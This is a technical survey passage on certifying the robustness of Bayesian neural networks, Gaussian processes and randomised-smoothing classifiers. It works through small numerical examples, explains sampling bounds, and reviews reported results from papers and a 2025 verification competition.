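- Variational inference chooses a simple distribution, typically an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as it can.
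- Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and then switches off a random selection of its weights on every run.

A certificate for a Bayesian network concerns the approximation, because the verifier has no access to the true posterior.

### Safe networks and safe averages

Some systems draw one set of weights and use the network it defines. Their users need to know how likely that network is to meet the specification on the whole region. For an input region T and a set S of safe outputs, this is

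P_safe = the probability, over w, that f_w(x) lies in S for every x in T

Other systems average the outputs of many randomly drawn networks and base a single decision on the average, so their users need to know whether that decision is safe for every x in T. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) call P_safe "probabilistic robustness" and the safety of the averaged decision "decision robustness".

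Either property can hold without the other. Suppose the weight w from z2 to z3 in the small two-input network is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.3, while all other weights stay fixed. For any w above 1, the largest value of y1 on the square is 2w, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The specification "y1 is at most 6.5" therefore holds when w is at most 3.25, which has probability 79.8%. The average of y1 is highest at the same corner, where it is 6, so the average meets the specification on the whole square even though about one network in five violates it.

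The gap can be much wider in classification. Suppose ten networks are equally likely, and each misclassifies one input in the region, a different one for each. If every network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on all other inputs, its average probability is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% everywhere. The averaged decision is therefore always correct, but P_safe is zero because every network misclassifies an input in the region.

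A few extreme networks can produce the opposite result. If w is 3 with probability 99% and 40 with probability 1%, then P_safe for y1 ≤ 6.5 is 99%. But the average y1 at the corner is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 80 = 6.74, which violates the specification.

For class probabilities, a high P_safe can still be enough to certify the average. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) shows that if "safe" means giving the correct class a probability above a, the average gives that class a probability of at least a × P_safe throughout the region. With a = 0.6 and P_safe of at least 0.9, the average is at least 0.54, so no other class can have a higher average probability.

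These definitions use the average over the whole weight distribution, whereas a real system averages the outputs from a finite number of weight draws. If the designer draws 50 sets of weights once and reuses them for every input, the 50 networks and their averaging step form one larger network with fixed weights. A deterministic verifier could in principle certify that network, with no probability in the certificate.

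### Drawing networks and verifying each one

In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw networks from the approximate posterior and check each with a deterministic verifier. They estimate the probability of robustness as the share that pass, and keep drawing until the estimate meets a chosen error and confidence.

This scheme checks two properties. The first is that no input in the region changes the class probabilities by more than a chosen δ. The second is that no input changes the label, where the label for the original image is itself drawn at random according to the class probabilities. An image for which the network splits its probability almost evenly between two classes will therefore often count as unsafe.

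Each check is like tossing a coin that lands on "pass" with an unknown probability p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of passes in n draws differs from p by more than θ with probability at most 2exp(−2nθ²). Setting this equal to the permitted error probability γ gives

n = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, n = ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060 networks. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the region, but both affect how long each verification run takes.

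Cardelli and colleagues use Pascal Massart's bound, which requires fewer draws when p is close to 0 or 1. Since p is unknown, they compute a confidence interval for it after every draw and use the end of the interval nearer to one half. If the permitted 1% chance of error is split equally between the interval and the final estimate, the number of draws required falls from 1,060 to about 513 once the interval lies entirely above 0.9.

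Their experiments use a looser target, an error of 0.075 at 92.5% confidence. The fixed rule requires 292 draws, while Massart's bound requires at most 181 when the interval lies above 0.9 and 171 when it lies below 0.1. If every network passes and the interval is the standard exact one for a binomial proportion, the procedure stops after 97 draws. But an interval recomputed after every draw has more chances to miss the true value than one computed once, so a user who strictly needs the stated confidence may prefer to fix the number of draws in advance.

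Counting networks for which the verifier returns "unknown" as failures still gives a valid lower bound on p. The bound is no longer valid if an attack replaces the verifier, because attacks can miss failures.

In their 2019 experiments, Cardelli and colleagues verified whole regions only for a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. They did so on two images, allowing one small feature of each to vary. Their verifier was DeepGO's nested Lipschitz search, which explains the restriction to a few pixels. On the full MNIST dataset and a two-class set of German traffic signs, they used gradient-based attacks instead. The traffic-sign network has about 4.3 million weights, but its results estimate resistance to those attacks and do not certify any region.

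### Adding up boxes of safe weights

The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues replaces the estimate with a proved lower bound on P_safe. It looks for boxes in the space of weights, each of which gives every weight a range. If every network in a box is safe on the whole input region, the probability of the box counts towards P_safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it.
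2. Propagate the input region and the box through the network together, to get bounds on the output that hold for every input and every set of weights in the box.
3. Keep the box if these bounds lie within the safe set.
4. Repeat, merge boxes that overlap, and add up the probabilities of the boxes that remain.

The draws only suggest where to look, so an unlucky draw can make the bound loose but cannot make it false. With independent normal weights, the probability of a box has an exact formula. If weight j has mean μj, standard deviation σj and range from lj to uj, the box has probability

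∏j [Φ((uj − μj)/σj) − Φ((lj − μj)/σj)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

In the small network, consider the box in which w lies between 2.75 and 3.25. Since z2 is never negative, w × z2 is at most 3.25 × z2. The linear relaxation with one split on z1 then gives y1 ≤ 6.5 on the whole square, so every network in the box is safe. The box has probability 59.5%, which is a lower bound on the true probability of safety, 79.8%. Adding the box from 2.25 to 2.75 raises the bound to 79.1%.

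The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues adds upper bounds on P_safe, which come from boxes of weights where every network is unsafe. When w lies between 3.25 and 3.75, the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 gives y1 = 2w, which is above 6.5 except at w = 3.25. This box has probability 19.6%, so P_safe is at most 80.4%.

The probability that the method can prove is lower when its bounds on the output are loose. For the small network, each bounding method certifies weights up to a different limit, and using more boxes cannot raise that limit.

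| Bounding method | Upper bound on y1 for weights up to w | Largest w proved safe | Best provable lower bound on P_safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2w + 2 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| Linear relaxation | 2w + 1 | 2.75 | 20.2% |
| Linear relaxation with one split on z1 | 2w | 3.25 | 79.8% (exact) |

Wicker and colleagues use intervals and linear relaxation without splitting. Both methods need an extra step in a Bayesian network because it multiplies weights by neuron values, and the weights vary as well as the values. For intervals, the smallest and largest products occur at the ends of the two ranges, so four multiplications are enough to find them. For linear relaxation, each product is enclosed between two planes.

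These products also mean that the exact methods for fixed networks cannot be used directly. A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain the product of two unknowns such as w × z2, and deeper networks multiply the unknown weights of several layers together. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) therefore keeps the box approach and improves the search by expanding safe boxes step by step, using the network's gradient to decide how. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its bounds were up to 40% tighter than those of earlier methods.

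The same idea applies to systems that act over many steps. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses boxes of weights to bound the probability that a controlled system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. The calculation has an exact formula when the posterior is normal, but otherwise needs numerical integration or sampling. If it uses sampling, the result is no longer a proved bound on the probability, and the same is true of results based on PREMAP2's sampled volumes.

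### Reported results and the number of weights

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For two properties that require a particular advisory throughout a region, the reported lower bounds on P_safe were 97.4% and 97.0% with intervals, and 98.0% and 98.7% with linear relaxation. For two properties that forbid an advisory, every bound was 99.99%. Linear relaxation took about five times as long, up to 12 minutes per property.

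For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the reported P_safe on MNIST was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. For two layers of 512 neurons (about 670,000 weights), the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws. But the L-infinity distance for the two-layer networks in this comparison was only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level, so the region contains no stored image other than the original.

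In 2023, Wicker and colleagues ran experiments that covered larger regions and also bounded the averaged decision. To compute this bound, they divide part of the weight space into boxes, multiply the lowest probability of the correct class in each box by the posterior probability of that box, and add the products. Weights outside the boxes contribute zero to the sum. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and the probability of the correct class never falls below 0.7 in any of them, the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.63.

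| Task | Network | Input region | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks, each with 125 hidden neurons | 1.8 million boxes that cover the input space | P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of boxes, below 0.05 for 21% |
| Strength of concrete | 100 hidden neurons | L-infinity ball around each test input | P_safe above 0.7 up to a distance of about 0.03 for a typical input |
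| Output of a power plant | 100 hidden neurons | L-infinity ball around each test input | P_safe above 0.7 up to a distance of about 0.18 for most inputs |
| MNIST | 128 hidden neurons | L-infinity ball around each of 1,000 images | Averaged decision robust up to a distance of 0.075, going by the mean bound |
| Two kinds of German traffic sign | Convolutional, 471,000 parameters | L-infinity distance of 2/255 | Averaged decision correct for 53.8% of 250 images |

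The collision-avoidance result would be valuable to a regulator. The system gives the correct advice on 92% of the data, but about 18% of its decisions are correct without being robust, according to Wicker and colleagues. It does worst on the two sharpest turns, where just over half of the boxes are safe, perhaps because the training data contain fewer examples of those turns.

However, the settings in the 2023 paper do not seem to account for these figures. The collision-avoidance experiments use five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations either side of the drawn weights. A normal variable has at most a 98.76% chance of falling in a range of that width. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases, so each box has a probability of at most 0.9876 to the power 1,255, or about 0.00000016. By the paper's formula, the five boxes have a combined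 probability below one in a million, so they cannot prove that P_safe exceeds 0.98. A single box would need to extend about 4.3 standard deviations either side of the mean to contain 98% of the posterior.

The mismatch is even larger for the MNIST and traffic-sign networks, which have many more weights and use similar settings. The boxes may have been wider than stated, or the program may have computed their probabilities differently. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem behind the method, but the figures in the table should not count as proved until someone explains the mismatch.

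Large weight spaces are a problem for any method of this kind. Wider boxes contain more probability, but they loosen the output bounds and are more likely to fail the safety check. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that both the computation and the looseness of the bounds grow quadratically with the number of neurons in successive layers.

Training that rewards robustness can make the bounds easier to prove, but it can also reduce accuracy. With ordinary training, the traffic-sign network classified 98% of test images correctly, but the method could not certify any images. With training that rewards robustness, accuracy was 72%, which Wicker and colleagues consider too low for deployment.

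The same bounds can certify that a network is uncertain, by proving that no class probability exceeds a threshold anywhere in the region. Wicker and colleagues report such proofs for 398 of 400 images of random noise and eight of ten nonsense traffic signs, with a threshold of 0.55. Such a certificate could help a system that hands control to a person when it is unsure, because an attacker could not make the network confident by changing the image within the region.

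*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends some of these ideas to variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a random code and reconstruct the input from that code. Its method, CIVET, reduces certified training of a random network to certified training of deterministic ones. Earlier work did the same for Bayesian networks by sampling their weights.

### How the approximate posterior changes the certificate

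A proof about the weight distribution does not correct errors in that distribution. Suppose the true posterior for w in the small network has a standard deviation of 0.3, but variational inference reports 0.1. The calculated probability that y1 stays at or below 6.5 then rises from 79.8% to 99.4%. The mean is unchanged and the calculation is correct, but the certificate greatly overstates the confidence that the training data justify.

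A 2019 comparison by Cardelli and colleagues suggests that the choice of inference method matters in practice. They trained networks of the same design on the same images using HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, with similar accuracy. As the input region grew or the permitted change in output shrank, the estimated probability of robustness fell gradually for HMC and variational inference but dropped sharply from 1 to 0 for dropout, as if the network were almost deterministic. They suggest that dropout may understate the uncertainty. This evidence comes from two images, although attacks on 50 MNIST images showed a similar pattern.

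Wicker and colleagues also found higher certified bounds for HMC than for variational inference in the collision-avoidance task. But an HMC posterior is a finite list of weight settings, and their method gives each setting its share of the probability and checks it as a fixed network. The bound is proved for that list and can differ from the value for the true posterior. If the deployed system uses exactly the same list, that difference doesn't affect its safety.

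An approximate posterior is generally not a problem if the system draws its weights from it. When a system samples its weights from the fitted normal distribution, the proof bounds exactly that system's P_safe. The approximation matters when someone interprets P_safe as the probability that a network is safe given the data. That interpretation also depends on the prior, which no verifier can check.

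### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. For regression with normally distributed noise, the posterior is another Gaussian process with exact formulas for its mean and variance, so it doesn't need to be approximated, although the user still has to choose a kernel.

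Even with exact formulas, the probability of safety over a region is hard to compute because it depends on all the inputs together. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten inputs whose outputs are independent and each safe with probability 85%, so all ten are safe with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%.

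For a continuous region, they prove an upper bound on the probability that the output falls by more than δ somewhere in the region:

probability ≤ exp(−η² / (2ξ)), where η = δ − m − F

Here m is the largest fall in the posterior mean, F is an upper bound on the expected size of the largest random fluctuation around that mean, and ξ is the largest variance of the change in output. The bound applies only if η is positive. For example, if δ = 0.5, m = 0.1, F = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01, then η = 0.3 and the probability is provably at most exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

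In a 2019 paper, Cardelli and colleagues applied the bound to MNIST with a kernel corresponding to a ReLU network with two infinitely wide hidden layers. They trained on 1,000 images and examined 14 small features in three test images, with pixel changes of up to 0.05 or 0.15. The larger changes almost doubled the bound for some features but made little difference for others. The guarantee is exact for the Gaussian process but only approximate for a real network of finite width, and Cardelli and colleagues note that nobody can compute the size of the error.

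Gaussian process classification again requires an approximate posterior, because class labels do not have normally distributed noise. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, start from a normal approximation and compute the lowest and highest class probability over an input region. They bound the mean and variance over the region, convert these into bounds on the class probability, and tighten them by branch and bound to any desired precision. The class probability is an average over the posterior, so the result certifies the averaged decision. The method always finishes, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the MNIST experiments vary only selected features.

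*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) bounds how easily any attack can turn a confident classification into a confident mistake, across the entire input domain. Blaas and colleagues point out that this bound applies to two classes and L0 changes, and that it ignores the posterior variance. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) covers both regression and classification in one framework and gives formulas for most commonly used kernels.

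Kwiatkowska reports that Gaussian processes become more robust with training, whereas researchers have observed trade-offs between robustness and accuracy in deep networks. Blaas and colleagues found the increase in robustness over training epochs on a synthetic dataset with two inputs, a spam dataset and part of MNIST. Expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior more accurately than the simpler Laplace method, also gave more robust classifiers. Training a Gaussian process usually means tuning a few kernel parameters rather than fitting millions of weights, so the contrast with deep networks may be weak evidence about Bayesian methods as such. Three small datasets cannot establish a general rule, and Kwiatkowska calls for more research.

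## Randomised smoothing as a statistical certificate

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a network's input and leaves its weights fixed. This turns the network into a new classifier whose decision provably stays the same within some distance of an input. The proof uses only the network's predictions.

Let f be the original network and σ the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

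g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + ε) = c, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε adds an independent normal error, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every number in the input.

For the small two-input network, we can calculate the vote exactly. We use the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, and count a tie as class 2. Ties occur when x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both zero or negative. Under the noise, these two quantities are independent, and their chances of being zero or negative are 1.7% and 24.0% respectively. Class 1 therefore wins the vote, with f returning class 1 on about 99.6% of noisy copies and class 2 on about 0.4%.

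### Why the radius follows from the vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the central theorem. Suppose f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and pA is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The argument has four steps:

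1. A change δ to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The decision is safe if f still gives A to more than half of the moved cloud.
2. We know only that the inputs that f labels A make up at least pA of the original cloud. The proof therefore assumes the arrangement of those inputs that loses the most probability when the cloud moves.
3. The cloud thins out most on the side it moves away from. In the worst arrangement, all the A inputs lie on that side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share pA of the original cloud, this boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.
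4. After the move, A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above 1/2 until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens at distance R.

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. In the worst case, a change of length 0.5 cuts A's share of the vote from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 cuts it to 50%. If pA is 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

No larger radius follows from pA alone, because f might have a flat boundary in the worst place. If f is linear, g makes the same decisions as f, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. Otherwise, R can be smaller than the distance to g's boundary. In the small network, the theorem gives a radius of 1.32, but the nearest input at which g changes its decision is about 1.44 away. The theorem's radius is smaller because the tie region is a corner, and the proof must also cover the case where it is a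 half-plane.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces earlier, looser bounds for the same construction to differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. It also describes a later proof of the tight bound that resembles the Lipschitz arguments used for fixed networks. If p(x) is A's share of the vote at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz continuous in L2 with constant 1/σ. This function starts at Φ⁻¹(pA) and must fall to zero before A can lose its majority, so the input must move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(pA). The designer sets the Lipschitz constant by choosing σ, whereas DeepGO needed a constant for the network itself.

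### Estimating the vote from samples

For a large network, nobody can calculate pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the label A.
3. Compute a binomial lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

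The second batch has to be fresh because the first step selects A for its high count in the first batch. If the wrong class happens to win the first batch, it will normally get less than half the votes in the second, and the procedure abstains. With σ = 0.5, a count of 90,000 out of 100,000 gives a lower bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 for a known probability of 0.90.

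The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if f gave every input the same label, so that the true radius was infinite, n unanimous votes would give a lower bound on pA of only 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

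### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate covers every change within its radius, including those an attacker designs with full knowledge of f, so it is stronger than a bound on the failure rate over random inputs. It is probabilistic only because it relies on sampling. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so a run over 50,000 images could produce about 50 false certificates.

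The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f, so a manufacturer that certified g but shipped f would have no guarantee. In the small network example, f ties at (0, 0), which is 1.12 from the starting point and inside the certified radius of 1.32. At that point g still returns class 1, because only a quarter of the noisy copies fall in the tie region.

A deployed system can certify only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. The guarantee still holds, because if the certified radius around the received image is at least r and the attacker moved the image by less than r, the original image lies inside the certified ball and the classifier gives it the same label.

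A deployed system also has to estimate g's decision from a finite vote. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close to decide. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force the system to abstain much of the time by finding a change within the radius that makes the vote almost even. Frequent abstention may itself be a hazard for a vehicle that must act on every camera frame. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead.

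The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes this assumption and has the system draw fresh noise for every query. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could search for a change that misleads f on those particular copies.

### Results on ImageNet

The number of noisy copies needed depends on the radius and the confidence, not on the size or architecture of f. A larger network only makes each run slower. Researchers could therefore use randomised smoothing to certify decisions on ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 values each at the usual resolution, when deterministic methods could not handle networks large enough for the task.

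The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images well. Ordinary networks do not, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at r = 0.5 and 37% at r = 1.0, compared with 16% at r = 0.5 for an earlier smoothing method. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one value to change over its whole range, or 1,000 values to change by about 0.03 each.

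More noise makes larger radii possible but reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In the same experiments, that accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

A denoiser, a model that removes noise from an image, can reduce this loss. The system adds noise, then runs the denoiser, then an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and classifier can together serve as f, and a poor denoiser makes the radius smaller without invalidating the certificate.

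Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, with a public classifier, and retrained neither. The diffusion model had 552 million parameters, and the classifier had 305 million and an accuracy of 88.6%. They ran the diffusion model for a single step because the full process tended to invent details that changed what the image showed. The smoothed system's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

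Two 2025 papers improved on this, at least at larger radii. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trained one model to handle the noise and classify the image in a single run. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) kept the separate denoiser but trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

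| Method | Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise (2019) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Public denoiser and classifier (2022) | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Single model for noisy images (2025) | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Classifier trained on denoiser mistakes (2025) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

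The figures in the last row are the highest, but they come from only 100 images. A result of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 82%, so the lead over 71.1% at r = 0.5 could easily be chance. The lead at r = 1.5 is too large to be chance.

Lei and colleagues claim an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over diffusion-based methods. Their baseline is a rerun of the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, which reached 61.0% at r = 0.5, while Carlini and colleagues originally reported 71.1%. Compared with the original results, the new model is worse at the two smallest radii and slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0, but its speed advantage is much clearer.

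Certified accuracy is low at r = 3.0 partly because of the sampling limit. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius requires at least 9,997 of the copies to receive the same label.

In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 56.1% for an ordinary smoothed ResNet at a radius of only 0.14. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image and aimed to reduce the computation needed for certification rather than to set an accuracy record.

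### The cost of certifying each input

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card, using up to 100,000 noisy copies of the image. For 50,000 images with the same limit on copies, *RRISE* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Denoisers can add to the computing time. Using 10,000 copies per image on a newer card, Lei and colleagues measured nearly four minutes per image for the 2022 method and 52 minutes for a variant that runs the denoiser several times and takes a vote. A shallower version of their own model took six seconds with the same number of copies.

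The sampling needed for certification may be acceptable if a manufacturer certifies a test set once, before release, but it is a much greater obstacle if the system needs a certificate for each new image while it operates. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore replace most of the sampling with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a held-out set of images and a method related to conformal prediction.

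This reduced the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, including 50 to choose the label. The share of images certified fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. The guarantee is also now an average over inputs, so up to 5% of future inputs may pass the test even though an attacker has changed their label. Those failures could all fall on one kind of input, such as a particular traffic sign. The original certificate limits the chance of error for each image separately, which someone worried about attacks on that sign would need.

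In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network with a linear function around the image to avoid running the network repeatedly. They calculate how the noise would affect this approximation and sample from the resulting distribution. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

Their confidence bound, however, covers the sampling error in the approximation but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. A linear approximation is accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise is large. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image has a typical L2 length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. The result is a valid statistical certificate for the real network only if the approximation error is bounded separately.

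### Weak guarantees in L-infinity

An L2 certificate also gives a weak L-infinity certificate. If each of an input's d numbers changes by t, the L2 length of the change is t√d. For d = 150,528, an L2 radius of 1 therefore covers changes of up to 1/388, or about 0.66/255, to every number at once. That is less than one grey level, so the original is the only stored image in that range. Covering a change of two grey levels to every number would require an L2 radius of about 3.04, and even the best method in the table certified only 29% of its test images at a radius of 3.0.

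The same L2 radius of 1 covers many stored images, including those in which up to 65,025 of the 150,528 numbers change by one grey level each. The certificate is weak only against changes spread over the whole image.

Other noise distributions do not solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that to certify a fixed L-infinity distance for every f, the standard deviation of the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √d, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise scales with d about as well as any noise distribution could.

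Higher resolution allows a larger L2 radius but does not improve the L-infinity guarantee. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Suppose the same picture has four times as many pixels along each side. Averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the L2 radius can both be four times larger. Dividing by √d, which is also four times larger, leaves the L-infinity guarantee unchanged.

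*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that the L2 radius itself shrinks as the number of inputs d grows. It relies on an earlier bound on that radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for any d. It shrinks only if σ has to fall as d grows. The paper proposes splitting the image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately.

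*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a more general limit. A method that uses only the probability that f classifies noisy copies of an input correctly cannot certify useful accuracy beyond a fixed L2 radius, or beyond an L-infinity radius proportional to 1/√d. The limit does not apply to methods that use more information about f.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one method of this kind, double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. This can rule out the flat boundary that the original proof must allow for. In the small network, where the tie region is a corner, it could bring the certified radius of 1.32 closer to the true 1.44. The survey's other remedy is to reduce the input dimension, on the theory that natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

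## How large a network and how large a region can be certified

No single network size marks the limit of exact verification. Each problem in the 2025 competition consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool settled a problem by proving the specification or finding a counterexample within that time. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 about two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

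The difficulty of certifying a network depends mostly on how many inputs may change, how far they may move, how many neurons become unstable as a result, and how the developers trained the network. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty, although a larger network takes longer to run and needs more memory.

### Why the parameter count misleads

The classifier with 138 million parameters is VGG-16, which labels ImageNet photographs. If one pixel may take any colour and the rest of the image stays fixed, only three of the 150,528 inputs vary. Each neuron in the first layer receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so the changed pixel reaches nine positions with 64 neurons each, or 576 of the layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons. The verifier can compute the layer's other neurons exactly by running the network once. The affected area grows from layer to layer.

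Verifiers can settle questions about some very large networks that have few inputs. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of networks with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, many of which are zero. α,β-CROWN settled all 32 questions about them. It settled 153 of 180 on a benchmark of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs and at most 1.1 million parameters.

The effect of unstable neurons is easiest to see when the function stays the same. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. For example, suppose that the value h entering a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, its output is h, and bound propagation treats it exactly. But h also equals

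2 + ReLU(h − 2) − ReLU(2 − h)

and both neurons in this expression are unstable. With a slope of 1/2 for the lower line, the linear relaxation now gives an upper bound of h + 0.5. The function has not changed, but the verifier has to split a neuron to recover what it knew before. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 questions in 2025, even though the rewritten networks came with three times the time limit.

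### What the leading tool settled in 2025

The table gives the results Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks. Each image question concerns local robustness around a single image.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may change | Time limit | Settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 flight measurements, over whole classes of encounters | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
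| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All 3,072 colour values | 100 s | 129 of 200 (64.5%) | 100 | 29 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | All 9,408 colour values | 100 s | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 137 | 38 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All 3,072 colour values, by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 125 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values | At most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 17 | 1 |
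| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 433 | 647 |

Exact methods have become much faster on small networks such as those in ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues first posed the ACAS Xu verification queries, the answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools answered all 186 queries within two minutes each.

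The VGG-16 result is impressive engineering, but it is weak evidence of how robust VGG-16 is. It covers only 18 questions, all about one network, and the pixels that could change were chosen at random. Even when every colour value in a region may change, the region can be tiny if each value may change only very slightly.

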